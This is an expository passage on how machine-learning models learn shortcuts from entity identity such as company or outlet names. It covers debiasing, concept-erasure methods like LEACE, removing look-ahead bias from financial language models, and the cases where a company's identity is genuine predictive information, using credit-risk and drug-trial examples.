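These results show that debiasing helped, but they are less reliable for ranking the two methods. Baly and colleagues trained each model once and tested it on one set of 12 outlets. When Zhou and colleagues repeated a similar test with different outlets, accuracy varied by more than 30 points, so the five-point advantage for triplets could disappear with a different 12 outlets. The two methods ranked in the same order with the LSTM, but it was tested on the same outlets.

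Liu, Zhang and colleagues (*POLITICS*, 2022) criticised grouping articles by topic. Articles on Japan's economy and on Indian troops both belong to the topic "Asia", so a triplet may train the encoder to place articles close together when they have little in common. They instead grouped articles on the same news story, from a collection of 3.7 million articles by 11 outlets. They also added a second kind of triplet, in which the negative example comes from the anchor's outlet but covers a different story. The encoder must then place two outlets' reports on one event closer together than two reports by one outlet on different events, so house style is a poor guide to which articles belong together.

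This version needs no exceptions, so developers can use it even when every article is labeled with its outlet's rating. But the model still learned leanings from outlet ratings, and the lookup rule fits those ratings perfectly. The resulting model beat three baselines on 8 of 11 tasks. The researchers split their AllSides articles by date rather than by outlet, so the results on those articles don't show whether the model still used the shortcut.

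### Adding information about the outlet back in

Baly and colleagues then gave the classifier information about each outlet, drawn from its Wikipedia page and from the Twitter bios of up to 1,000 of its followers. They converted the bios into vectors and averaged them. The table shows accuracy on unseen outlets, using BERT for the articles.

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Article, after triplet training | 51.4% |
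| Wikipedia page only | 41.9% |
| Wikipedia page and article, after triplet training | 49.8% |
| Followers' biographies only | 62.7% |
| Followers' biographies and article, no debiasing | 63.1% |
| Followers' biographies and article, after triplet training | 72.0% |

Unlike an outlet's name, its followers' biographies help the model even when the outlet was not in the training data, because the model can compare the outlet's followers with those of outlets that were. All articles from an outlet share the same biographies, so the biographies-only classifier gives them all the same leaning. Its score of 62.7% amounts to getting seven or eight of the 12 outlets right.

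Adding the article raised accuracy by only 0.4 points without debiasing, but by 9.3 points after triplet training. According to the researchers, the ordinary encoder mostly captured which outlet had published the article, and the biographies already supplied better information about that. The Wikipedia pages helped much less, and adding them to the debiased articles lowered accuracy slightly. Whether a model should use descriptions of the outlet at all depends on the task.

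### Rebalancing and swapping names

Developers can also change the training data so that identity no longer predicts the label. In the two-company example, company A defaulted in 90% of its records and B in 10%. If each of A's repayments and each of B's defaults counts nine times, both companies appear to default half the time. The name is then useless, so the model has to learn from the accounts. Zech and colleagues did something similar when they equalised the pneumonia rates of two hospitals, and their network then worked about as well at a third hospital as at the first two.

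Rebalancing reduces the effective sample size. With these weights, 200 records give estimates about as precise as those from 72 equally weighted records. If only 3.1% of each company's records were exceptions, each exception would need to count about 31 times, and the effective sample size would be about 12% of the original. Weighting cannot balance the record of a company that has only ever defaulted.

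Developers can break the link between name and label without discarding records by replacing each company's name in the training data with another company's and keeping the label. If every name is random, the name no longer predicts anything. If only half the records get a random name, records with A's name default 70% of the time, and the name's contribution to the log-odds falls from 2.20 to 0.85. Choosing replacements from the same industry preserves what the name indicates about industry.

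Unlike masking, this lets the developer use ordinary text with real names once the model is trained. But replacing "Norvale" with another retailer's name leaves in the 82 stores and the chief executive, which also identify the company. Both methods also make the model ignore the habitual late payer's name, even though that name was a useful proxy.

### Removing identity from the vectors

*Linear erasure* works on a trained model's embeddings, so it does not require retraining the network. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced a step-by-step version called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. In the bank's case, the developer would:

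1. Train a linear classifier to tell the companies apart from the embeddings.
2. Find the direction in the embeddings that the classifier uses, and flatten the data along it so that every record has the same value there.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until none does better than guessing.

Removing one direction is usually not enough because several directions can each reveal part of the identity. But *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that removing the direction between the two groups' average embeddings protects about as well in one step as INLP does in 35. The single step also changed the rest of the embedding less, although INLP did better on one test of word associations.

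*LEACE* (2023) explains why the averages matter. It proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average embedding. Its method, least-squares concept erasure, achieves this with the smallest possible average change to the embeddings:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here x is a record's embedding and μ is the average embedding over all records. W rescales the embedding so that its components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P picks out the part that is correlated with identity, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The method subtracts the result from x.

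The guarantee holds exactly only for the records used to calculate μ, W and P, so a new company may still stand out. It also covers only linear classifiers, and *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that more flexible ones can recover the erased information. Equalising the averages of k companies can require removing k − 1 directions, so with 1,000 companies the method could wipe out a 768-number embedding entirely.

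### When erasing identity erases the label

Erasure also removes useful information if identity and label are closely related. Suppose a network summarises each loan from companies A and B in two numbers. The first comes only from the accounts and is +1 for a default and −1 for a repayment, plus random noise with standard deviation 1. The second is +1 for A and −1 for B.

Because A defaults more often, its average for the first number is 0.8, while B's is −0.8. LEACE must remove that difference, even though the first number comes from the accounts. It subtracts 0.8 times the second number from the first, and sets the second to zero. A's defaults, which are most of its records, now average 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 instead of 1, and B's repayments, which are most of its records, average −0.2 instead of −1. The noise is as large as before, so the accuracy of predicting default whenever the first number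 is positive falls from 84% to 62%. If the outcome matched the company in 96.9% of records, as leaning matched outlet in Baly and colleagues' data, the gap between the averages for A's defaults and B's repayments would shrink from 2 to 0.12.

A better eraser of the same kind cannot avoid this. Suppose a score averages 1 for defaults and 0 for repayments at both companies. It then averages 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, so it reveals a lot about the company. Equalising those averages requires either making the score the same for defaults and repayments, which destroys the signal, or making it differ between the companies for the same outcome, which leaves identity in the embedding. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any two-valued label and attribute that are associated.

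They propose requiring equal averages only among records with the same label. In the example, the first number already meets that condition because it averages 1 among defaults at both companies, so the eraser would leave it unchanged and remove the identity information from the second. Accuracy from the accounts would stay at 84%. The company would still be partly predictable from the outcome, which is unavoidable if the model is to predict the outcome at all.

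He, Li and colleagues tested this on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, using four image models. In all four models, a classifier could still detect the erased attribute among pictures with the same label after ordinary LEACE. They also tested chest X-rays, where the label was a collapsed lung and the attribute to remove was a chest tube, which doctors often insert to treat a collapsed lung. The new version, TC-LEACE, recovered most of the accuracy that LEACE had lost, and the tube remained about as hard to detect within each diagnosis. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) also reports that erasure can look successful overall while classifiers still recover the concept within each class.

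TC-LEACE needs both labels for every record used to fit it, and every combination of the two labels must occur. If company A has never repaid a loan, it has no repayments to compare with company B's. Like the triplets, the method therefore depends on records that are exceptions to a company's usual outcome.

Holsteg and colleagues' method, SPLICE, equalises the averages over all records, as LEACE does, but also keeps the covariance between the embedding and the label unchanged. They compared the two methods on identifying professors from biographies without using gender, and on detecting abuse in online comments without using the comments' language. The more closely label and attribute were related in training, the more SPLICE outperformed LEACE on test data where they were unrelated.

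SPLICE's advantage over LEACE depends on how the developer trains the final classifier. Holsteg and colleagues prove that if the developer refits a linear classifier without a penalty on its weights, the two methods give identical predictions, because both remove the same directions. SPLICE only makes the remaining information easier for a penalised classifier to use. SPLICE also keeps a label signal while equalising the overall averages, so the result of He, Li and colleagues implies that it must leave some identity information within each label.

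The choice of eraser matters more when nobody refits the model. In one experiment, language models had to choose between "he" and "she" after a profession. The aim was to remove stereotypes about plumbers and nurses while keeping facts, such as a waitress being a woman. Before erasure, a one-unit rise in the factual score multiplied the odds of "he" by 19.0 in Llama 3 8B. LEACE reduced this factor to 7.7, and SPLICE reduced it to 13.4. Both methods removed nearly all of the stereotype's influence. But in the two Llama 2 models, SPLICE raised the factual effect well above its original level.

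None of these experiments erased company names. The closest evidence comes from Carretero and colleagues' pathology study, where correcting for the medical centre usually lowered performance. This would be expected if centre and diagnosis were correlated in the training slides.

### Subtracting what a language model remembers

Erasing a company from a language model would also remove useful background. An analyst running a historical test mainly wants to remove the model's memory of what happened after the test period. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) try to do this with FinCAD, a method that works while the model writes its answer.

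A language model gives every possible next word a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. FinCAD runs the model on two prompts. The first contains the financial data and asks for a decision. The second gives only the company and date, and encourages the model to recall what happened. The corrected score for each word is

(1 + α) × score with the data − α × score from memory.

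Suppose the model scores "buy" at 2 and "sell" at 1 given the data, which makes "buy" 73% likely. Given the memory prompt, it scores "buy" at 3 and "sell" at 0. With α = 0.5, the corrected scores are 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for "buy" and 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 for "sell", so the two become equally likely.

The researchers use an automatic search to find the memory prompt that best recalls share-price movements from 2005 to 2015. They also vary α by company and date. For each decision, they measure how uncertain the model is about whether the share went up or down, as an entropy H that runs from 0 (certain) to 1 (undecided). They compare it with the model's average H̄ for that company over twelve fixed dates between 2006 and 2015, and with the spread σ of those twelve values:

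α = α_max × min(1, σ/σ_ref) × max(0, (H̄ − H)/Δ),

up to a fixed maximum, where σ_ref and Δ are constants set for each model. If the model is equally confident about Nvidia on every date, σ is small and FinCAD subtracts little, because the confidence probably reflects a general opinion. If it is unusually certain about one date, FinCAD subtracts more.

This rule would miss a model that remembered every quarter perfectly. H measures only how certain the model is, not whether it expects a rise or a fall, and this model would also be certain on all dates. Its σ would therefore be zero, and FinCAD would subtract nothing.

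Li and colleagues first tested FinCAD on trading in five large US companies from 2010 to 2020. It cut the average return by 45% for Qwen2.5-14B and by 19% for Phi-4. Trading Nvidia, Qwen turned $100,000 into $237,000 with FinCAD, compared with $1,089,000 without it. In 2025, after the models' training cutoffs, FinCAD barely changed the results for either model. The difference suggests that FinCAD acts on what the models remember, but lower returns do not show that the corrected figures are right. Holding Nvidia throughout the decade would have produced $1,379,000, so interfering with a model's decisions could also have lowered its returns.

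### Does it work better than masking?

A second experiment compared FinCAD with masking. Eleven language models traded a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and the researchers ranked them by Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its volatility. If a correction removes memory, a model's rank for 2010–2020 should be closer to its rank for 2025. The table shows the average correlation between the rankings for the two periods, where 1 means the same order.

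| Correction for 2010–2020 | Correlation with the 2025 ranking |
|---|---|
| None | 0.779 |
| Placeholders for company names and tickers | 0.547 |
| Stronger instruction to ignore later events | 0.482 |
| FinCAD | 0.846 |

FinCAD lowered the 2010–2020 Sharpe ratio of all eleven models, whereas placeholders raised it for seven. But FinCAD's advantage over no correction is small and depends on one model, Qwen2.5-14B, which ranked near the top for 2010–2020 and seventh for 2025. FinCAD moved Qwen down, and without Qwen it did not improve the correlation. The researchers ran each condition once, had only one year of later data, and present the correlations as descriptive.

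The comparison also puts masking at a disadvantage, because the models received summaries calculated from prices. If the prices are recognisable, replacing "SPY" with "[ticker 1]" would hide little. The placeholders may have disrupted the models without hiding the fund. The experiment did not test news or earnings calls, so it gives no reason to prefer FinCAD to entity neutering for those texts.

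### Steering a large model with two small ones

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, published a related method, divergence decoding, in December 2025. It obtains the unwanted memory from a separate model. The developer trains one small model on text to forget, such as reports after 2010, and another on text to keep. Each word's probability in the large model then changes in proportion to

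P × (q/p)^α,

where P is the large model's probability, p that of the small model trained on the text to forget, and q that of the other small model.

Suppose the large model gives a 60% probability to the company that a buyer later acquired. The "forget" model gives it 50% and the "keep" model 10%. With α = 1, that company gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.12, and all other answers together get 0.4 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.72. The company's probability therefore falls to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.72), or about 14%. A second version of the method bans the words whose probability under the "forget" model most exceeds their probability under the "keep" model.

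Merchant and Levy tested this on Gemma 3, using two models with 4 billion parameters to steer one with 27 billion. They chose 41 takeovers that the large model remembered and the small one mostly did not. They then asked which companies the buyer might consider acquiring, as if it were the end of the year before the takeover. Both versions significantly reduced how often the large model named the real target. The right amount of reduction is hard to judge, though, because a good analyst at the time would have guessed some of the targets.

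A second test concerned opinion rather than look-ahead bias. When the large model was asked to pick shares for a portfolio, the airlines' older reputations influenced its choices, although Southwest's and United's fortunes had since reversed. The "forget" model learned from reports on 2014–2016 and the "keep" model from reports on 2022–2024, and the steered model's choices changed accordingly. FinCAD, by contrast, tries to leave general opinions in place. Merchant and Levy's method can target either kind of knowledge, but the developer has to know what to remove and collect text about it.

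The method is also sensitive to format. If the large model writes "1." and then a company's name, while a small model would most likely produce a ticker symbol there, the difference between the two small models may be mostly noise.

### Models that never read the later text

Suppressing a memory leaves it in the model's weights, where some of it may still affect the answer. Training only on text published before the test period avoids the problem, provided the text is dated correctly. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, released a series of such models, ChronoGPT-Instruct, with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024.

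The base models learned from web pages, news and scientific papers that carried dates. Turning them into chat models required examples of instructions and answers, many of them written recently. The researchers had GPT-4.1 check each example and kept only the roughly 425,000 that it judged, with the highest confidence, to need no knowledge from after 1999.

To check for leaks, they asked the models to complete sentences about US presidents and major events. The models were right in 76 of 80 cases about events before their cutoffs, and in none of 76 cases about events after them. No model correctly named a future president either. These tests would catch a leak about COVID-19, but probably not one about a medium-sized company's bankruptcy.

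The researchers then ran a trading test on news headlines from January 2007 to July 2023. For each year, they used the model whose training text ended the year before.

| Model | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| ChronoGPT-Instruct, no later text | 0.95 |
| Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat | 1.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1.76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.38 |

The researchers divide 0.95 by 1.76 and conclude that at least 54% of the predictability remains without leakage. The rest may come from look-ahead bias or from the other models' greater ability. Ability clearly matters, since the smaller Llama model did worst even though its training text covered the period. The 54% is also imprecise, because each Sharpe ratio has a standard error of roughly 0.25 over 16.5 years.

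They also found that the models with the latest cutoffs did not do best throughout the test period, which they take as evidence that look-ahead bias is modest. The result could also mean that recall and distraction partly cancelled out, as Glasserman and Lin suspected in their own test.

The three methods have very different costs. In the table, MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

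| | FinCAD | Divergence decoding | ChronoGPT-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | A prompt search for each model and twelve questions for each company | Training two small models for each body of text to forget | Training a new language model for each cutoff |
| Extra computing per word | About double | About 30% for a 27-billion-parameter model and two 4-billion ones | None |
| Access needed | Next-word scores | Next-word scores | None, since the models are public |
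| Effect on general ability | Average benchmark change from +2.2 to −4.3 points, depending on the model | MMLU score lower by 0.4 or 2.9 points, depending on the version | An automatic judge preferred its answers to those of Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat only 13–17% of the time |

With FinCAD, DeepSeek-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 21.3 points, a large loss that is not apparent from the averages. Li and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. An analyst whose commercial model returns only text can't use FinCAD or divergence decoding as tested, but can still use masking.

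ChronoGPT's weakness comes mainly from a lack of data. Its base models learned from 70 billion words and word fragments, while Qwen-1.5-1.8B learned from 2.2 trillion. Much of the text used to train today's leading models is recent, so it may be impossible to train an equally capable model with a 2005 cutoff.

A date limit also doesn't prevent the distraction effect, because a model trained on text up to 2006 may still associate a famous bank's name with good news and score the bank's 2008 news too favourably. To prevent this, an analyst would have to mask the names or swap them in training, and would lose any useful background the names provided.

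## When identity is real information

Masking, erasure and date limits can remove useful information along with a shortcut. Before using any of them, a developer needs to know whether the company's name provides information worth keeping.

### Four conditions

The name must improve the prediction even when the model already has the measured facts. Statisticians write this as a *conditional mutual information* above zero:

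I(Y; E | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, E) > 0,

where Y is the outcome, E the entity and X the facts. H(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor could reach with the facts alone, and H(Y | X, E) is the lowest it could reach with the name as well. The difference is therefore what the best possible predictor gains from the name. In the two-company example, the gain is 0.611 − 0.295 = 0.316. A shipping company that often defaults because of its heavy debts fails this condition if the table lists those debts and equally indebted companies default just as often.

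A developer should measure the gain on later records that the model has not trained on, because adding names can only improve the fit to the training records.

The link between the name and the outcome must also still hold when the bank uses the model. Suppose the building firm whose owner always paid late passes to his daughter, who pays on time. The firm's old records still associate its name with default, even though it no longer pays late.

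The company must appear again in that period. A bank gains nothing from learning the names of start-ups that each borrow only once, even if their habits last.

Finally, the labelers must not have based the label on which company made the statement. Suppose a compliance team wants to detect misleading environmental claims, and labels every statement by a certain oil company "misleading" because the company is on a campaign group's list. The company's name will predict the label perfectly, even for a statement about where its head office is. The name also meets the other three conditions, so no test against these labels will reveal the problem. To find it, the team would have to judge a sample of statements individually, without using the list.

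### Informative, invariant or necessary

Language model researchers have tried to define which features a model should ignore. Gardner and colleagues treat every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious in tasks that require understanding language. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) separates two questions that this view combines: whether a word helps predict the label, and whether changing the word would change the label.

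Suppose half of a set of restaurant reviews are about pizza and half are about sushi, and 80% of the pizza reviews are favourable but only 20% of the sushi reviews are. The word "pizza" then predicts a favourable review. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" leaves the review favourable, so the label is *counterfactually invariant* to the dish. Conversely, if reviewers write "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" equally often, neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label by itself, although changing either one reverses it.

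Eisenstein wants to remove artefacts, meaning features that predict the label although the label is invariant to them, because such correlations often fail on new data. He argues that finding them takes knowledge of the subject. For example, the sentiment of a film review should be invariant to the actors' identities, though it won't be independent of them, since some actors choose better films.

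Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities to describe how a feature relates to a label. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the label would change if the feature changed and the rest of the text stayed the same. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label would change that text's label to this one. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" has a high probability of necessity but a low probability of sufficiency, so a model has to combine it with the surrounding words.

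Removing a necessary feature makes a model less accurate. Joshi and colleagues showed this with a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, using iterative nullspace projection to erase features from its embeddings. Accuracy dropped sharply when they erased the amount of word overlap between the two sentences, which matters to the judgment, but hardly changed when they erased a planted "!!" that had nothing to do with the meaning.

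Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn invariance into a requirement for the model. The analyst chooses a property Z that should not influence predictions. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′, where X(z) is the input as it would have been with Z set to z and all else unchanged.

In one experiment, models predicted whether readers would find an Amazon clothing review helpful, with the review's sentiment as Z. The training data was arranged so that helpfulness and favourable sentiment went together in only 30% of reviews. When that share rose to 80% in the test data, an ordinary model did worse than guessing. A training penalty designed to encourage invariance improved accuracy on such shifted data, but lowered it somewhat on data like the training set.

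Invariance can also rule out sound evidence. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which is more helpful. A model that is invariant to sentiment must ignore the extra detail that enthusiasm produced, "even when this information is useful in every domain", as Veitch and colleagues put it. How much evidence the model loses therefore depends on the analyst's choice of Z. If a bank chooses the printed name, the model loses only the name, but if it chooses the company itself, the model must also ignore everything in the accounts that results from the company's identity, including a long habit of borrowing heavily.

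### Where the three accounts disagree about a company name

None of these papers discusses company names in loan records, so applying them to that case takes some inference. The fictional retailer Norvale, from the earlier example, announces 10,000 layoffs.

Under all three accounts, the model should ignore Norvale's name when judging whether the announcement's tone is cheerful. The name may correlate with tone in the training data, but the tone would be the same with any other name.

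If the task is to judge what the layoffs mean for Norvale's credit, the model may need the name. As in Wu and colleagues' example, the same layoffs can call for opposite judgments at different companies. For Joshi and colleagues, the name would be like the word "not", a feature that the model must combine with others. Eisenstein would not count it as an artefact, because changing it can change the right answer. Veitch and colleagues' result on enthusiastic reviewers implies that requiring the prediction to stay the same when the name changes would discard useful information.

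The late-paying builder is a hard case because his firm's name predicts default, but printing a different name on the loan application would not make him pay on time. If the definitions are read literally, the name is irrelevant under Joshi and colleagues' and an artefact to remove under Eisenstein's, so a lender who followed either one would discard good evidence.

These researchers probably disagree because they had different tasks in mind. In sentiment analysis, the text contains everything that determines the label, so a name cannot stand in for a missing fact. A loan's label comes from a later event, and some of that event's causes are missing from the record. For a lender, the question is whether the outcome might change if a different company with the same accounts took out the loan. In the builder's case it might, because the owner would be different.

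Veitch and colleagues' theory handles this case better because it makes the risk explicit. They prove that, under certain conditions, an invariant model has the best worst-case performance when the accidental link between Z and the outcome can change freely. A lender with good reason to expect the link to hold does not need to plan for the worst case. In the two-company example, using the name gives 90% accuracy if the companies keep their habits and 10% if they swap them, while the accounts alone give 70% either way. Using the name therefore gives higher accuracy on average if the chance of a swap is below 25%, since at 25% the average is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7.

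The accounts also need different tests. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes *invariance tests*, which change something that should not matter, from *sensitivity tests*, which make the smallest change that should reverse the label. A swap test is an invariance test, so it suits the question about tone. To check whether a model relies too heavily on a name that should matter, a tester can use a sensitivity test, keeping "Norvale" and changing the news from bad to good.

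The result of such a test depends on how difficult the new text is. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa on pairs of sentences that shared most of their words, but in which the second sentence did not follow from the first. RoBERTa was right on 93.6% of the pairs from an ordinary collection, but on only 56.2% of those from a collection that also contained unfamiliar grammar.

### The track records of drug developers

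Drug trials are a practical case where identity seems to help. Each trial has a sponsor, the organisation that leads or funds it. *Machine Learning with Statistical Imputation for Predicting Drug Approvals* (Lo, Siah and Wong, 2018) predicted which drugs would win approval. *Machine-learning models for predicting drug approvals and clinical-phase transitions* (Siah, 2017), an earlier thesis supervised by Lo, describes data on several thousand drug-disease pairs from 2003 to 2015, with over 140 features.

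According to Baxter's *How MIT researchers used AI to improve drug approvals*, the models reached an AUC of 0.78 for drugs in phase 2, the middle stage of human testing, and 0.81 for drugs in phase 3, the last stage before approval. The sponsor's track record was among the most important features, along with trial results, recruitment speed, trial duration and earlier approval for another disease.

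This suggests that a sponsor's history contains information that the other features lack, perhaps about the sponsor's skill in choosing drugs or designing trials. But the AUCs measure the whole model's performance, so they don't show how much accuracy would fall without the track record.

*CT Open* (2026), a platform for predicting trial outcomes, offers a more direct measure, the drop in a model's score when one group of features is shuffled between trials. The score is macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and weights each outcome equally. In a logistic regression, shuffling the sponsor's name lowered the score by 0.0040. Shuffling the sponsor's class, a broad category of organisation, lowered it by 0.0119, about three times as much. In a random forest, shuffling the class lowered the score by only 0.0025, compared with 0.0223 for the medical conditions under study.

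These effects are small, and they probably understate the value of identity, because the sponsor's name and class overlap and the model can still use one when the other is shuffled. Still, the comparison is a reason to try a general description of the sponsor before its name.

A sponsor's record is also useful only if the same sponsor keeps running the drug's trials. *Automatically Labeling Clinical Trial Outcomes* (2024) describes a program that links a drug's trials from one phase to the next. The lead sponsor was the worst single feature for linking them, probably because trials often change sponsors as funding changes. Adding it to the other features improved the results for phase 1 trials, whose sponsors rarely change before phase 2, but generally made them worse for later phases. A model developer who attributes a drug to its first sponsor may therefore be using the record of a company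 that no longer runs the trials.

### Companies that keep borrowing heavily

Evidence on corporate debt covers a much longer period. In *Back to the Beginning*, Lemmon, Roberts and Zender (2008) studied nonfinancial US companies from 1965 to 2003, using 225,839 yearly records. Their main outcome was *book leverage*, a company's debt divided by its total assets.

Each year they sorted the companies into four equal groups by leverage, then followed each group for 20 years. The highest group's average fell from 55% to 35% and the lowest group's rose from 3% to 19%, which still left a gap of 16 points.

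They then measured how much of the variation a *firm fixed effect* could explain. This is a separate constant for each company, like the one-hot columns in the bank's table. The adjusted R² below is the share of variation that a regression explains, corrected for the number of inputs.

| Inputs | Adjusted R² for book leverage |
|---|---|
| Calendar year only | 1% |
| Firm effects only | 60% |
| Year, industry, size, profitability, tangible assets and market value relative to book value | 18% |
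| Same, with firm effects instead of industry | 63% |
| Larger set of known determinants | 29% |
| Same, with firm effects instead of industry | 65% |

The rise from 29% to 65% is the most relevant result because it compares predictions from measured facts with and without the company's identity. The differences also predated the companies' stock-market listings, since those with high leverage while private still tended to have high leverage after going public.

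These results concern debt levels, not defaults, and a lender can usually read a company's debt in its accounts. But the results make it plausible that companies differ in lasting ways that the usual variables don't capture.

### How long do the differences last?

A firm effect reflects the company's average over all the years in the data, including years a forecaster could not yet have seen. In *How Stable Are Corporate Capital Structures?*, DeAngelo and Roll (2011) therefore tested how well a company's leverage in one year predicted its leverage in a later year, using data on 15,096 industrial companies from 1950 to 2008.

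The R² between companies' leverage in two different years was about 0.8 for consecutive years, 0.4 for years five apart, almost 0.2 for ten and slightly below 0.1 for twenty. Of the companies listed for at least 20 years, 69.5% spent time in three or more of the four leverage groups. Kodak, for example, had almost no debt for many years before its leverage rose sharply in the 1980s.

DeAngelo and Roll also found that short histories make firm effects look stronger. More than half of the companies had nine or fewer years of data, and leverage changes little over a few years. For 24 large companies, firm effects explained 54.3% of the variation in leverage over 20 years but 27.1% over 75.

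They then simulated companies whose leverage drifted at random, with no target. Firm effects still explained 77.1% of the variation, because leverage that had drifted upwards tended to stay high for a while. The simulated leverage was far more persistent than real leverage, so the result shows only that a high R² for firm effects does not prove a permanent trait.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. DeAngelo and Roll confirmed that the groups' averages still differed after 19 years, at 17.5%, 22.2%, 25.5% and 30.4%. But only 40.6% of the companies that began in the highest group were in it then, compared with the 25% expected by chance. A company's identity is therefore good evidence about its debt next year but weak evidence 20 years out. Another challenge, *On the Persistence of Capital Structure*, argues that an ordinary regression without firm effects gives a less biased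 account of why companies differ.

Part of the lasting difference may come from managers. Staneva (2024), in *CEO turnovers and capital structure persistence*, describes firm effects as a noisy proxy for managers. Companies that kept the same chief executive for a long time were more likely to keep their debt within a narrow range, and large changes in debt followed soon after a new chief executive took office.

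This doesn't prove that the new executive caused the changes, since a board may replace its chief executive because it already wants a different financial policy. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2011) tried to avoid that problem by studying executive changes whose causes were unrelated to the company's policies. Their title, *Managers Who Lack Style*, suggests scepticism about the influence of individual managers. A new chief executive is still a reason for a bank to check whether the company's old record applies.

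### Giving a short record less weight

*Partial pooling* lets a model use a company's record without trusting a few cases too much. Suppose the average default rate among a bank's borrowers is 20%. A Beta(2, 8) prior represents what the bank expects of a company before seeing its record. It has the same effect as ten imaginary records, two of them defaults, so the estimate is

(2 + company's defaults) / (10 + company's records).

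| Company's record | Raw default rate | Estimate | Weight on its own record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No records | None | 2/10 = 20% | 0% |
| 3 defaults in 4 | 75% | 5/14 = 36% | 29% |
| 30 defaults in 40 | 75% | 32/50 = 64% | 80% |

This is the smoothed formula for target encoding, with p = 0.2 and a = 10. The value of a should depend on how much true default rates vary between companies. A Beta(2, 8) prior corresponds to a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. If the standard deviation were only 4 points, a Beta(20, 80) prior would fit better. A record of 3 defaults in 4 would then more likely be due to bad luck, and the estimate would be 23/104 = 22%.

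The formula treats each record as separate evidence. Twelve quarterly records of the same default are closer to one event than to twelve, so the bank should count them once. The formula also assumes that a company's default rate doesn't change, which DeAngelo and Roll's results make doubtful for long periods. A simple remedy is to give old records less weight. If all 40 records, including the 30 defaults, are years old and the bank gives each record a quarter of its normal weight, they count as 7.5 defaults in 10 records, and the estimate falls from 64% to 9.5/20 = 47.5%.

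### Companies without a record

A bank would normally combine the company's record with the facts of the loan. One way is to write

log-odds of default = s(x) + u,

where s(x) is a score from the facts and u is an adjustment for the company. Partial pooling keeps u close to zero until the company has a substantial record. For a new company, u is zero and the prediction depends only on the facts.

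This fallback works only if the model has learned to use the facts, and it may not learn to if the name alone predicts the outcome well. A developer can replace the name with "unknown" in some of the training records, so that the model has to predict those outcomes without it. Testing on an entity-held-out split then shows how well the fallback works.

Measured traits can often replace the name. For the late-paying builder, the bank could record how many days late he paid his suppliers over the past two years. Unlike the name, this figure is available for a firm that has never borrowed from the bank, and it changes if he starts paying on time. Similarly, Baly and colleagues' model could use followers' biographies for outlets it had not seen in training.

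Firm effects can help a developer decide which traits to look for. *An Empirical Assessment of Empirical Corporate Finance* recommends treating the variation they explain as a sign of where researchers need better measurements. If the name improves predictions for existing borrowers, the bank can add payment delays, the owner's earlier businesses and other likely traits, then check how much the name still helps. Once the name adds almost nothing, the bank can drop it. The bank should calculate each trait only from information available before the loan, and use broad ranges where exact figures would identify a company.

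### When the company changes

A change of name, owner or management tests whether the model's information about a company still applies.

If Norvale only changes its name, its debts, managers and customers stay the same, so its predicted default rate should too. If swapping the old name for the new one changes the prediction a lot, the model is relying on the name itself, perhaps because a language model was trained on a lot of text about "Norvale" and none about the new name. In a table of loans, a permanent company number would link the renamed company to its old record.

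A merger is harder because the new company has two histories. If Norvale buys a small rival and Norvale's finance department takes over the borrowing, Norvale's record is probably the better guide, but the rival's record may be better if the rival's managers take charge. If the bank can't tell which record to prefer, it can give both less weight and rely more on the current accounts.

The same approach works when a company changes management. Suppose the company with 30 defaults in 40 records gets a new chief executive, and the bank counts each earlier record as half a record. The estimate falls from 64% to (2 + 15)/(10 + 20) = 57%, and later records will move it faster than they would have moved the original estimate.

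The bank can use past mergers and management changes to test how much to discount a company's old records. It can compare its prediction errors before and after each change with its errors for similar companies that did not change. If errors rise only for the companies that changed, their old records had too much weight.

### Prediction, fairness and law

A name can meet all four conditions and still be unfair to use. Suppose a small firm has its owner's surname, which indicates his ethnic background. If lenders have long charged people from that background higher interest, more of their firms may have defaulted as a result. The surname would then predict default, and a bank that used it to set interest rates would help perpetuate the pattern.

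Veitch and colleagues connect invariance to several definitions of fairness. *Demographic parity* requires predictions to be independent of group membership. *Equalised odds* requires this only among people with the same outcome, such as those who repaid. The two are usually incompatible. Under the conditions they study, a model that is counterfactually invariant to group membership satisfies one or the other, depending on how the data arose. They leave open whether developers should adopt invariance as the basic standard of fairness.

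Whether a bank may lawfully use a name depends on the country and the kind of decision, and measuring accuracy cannot settle it. Replacing the name with measured traits does not settle it either, because a postcode or the owner's first language may reveal the same background.
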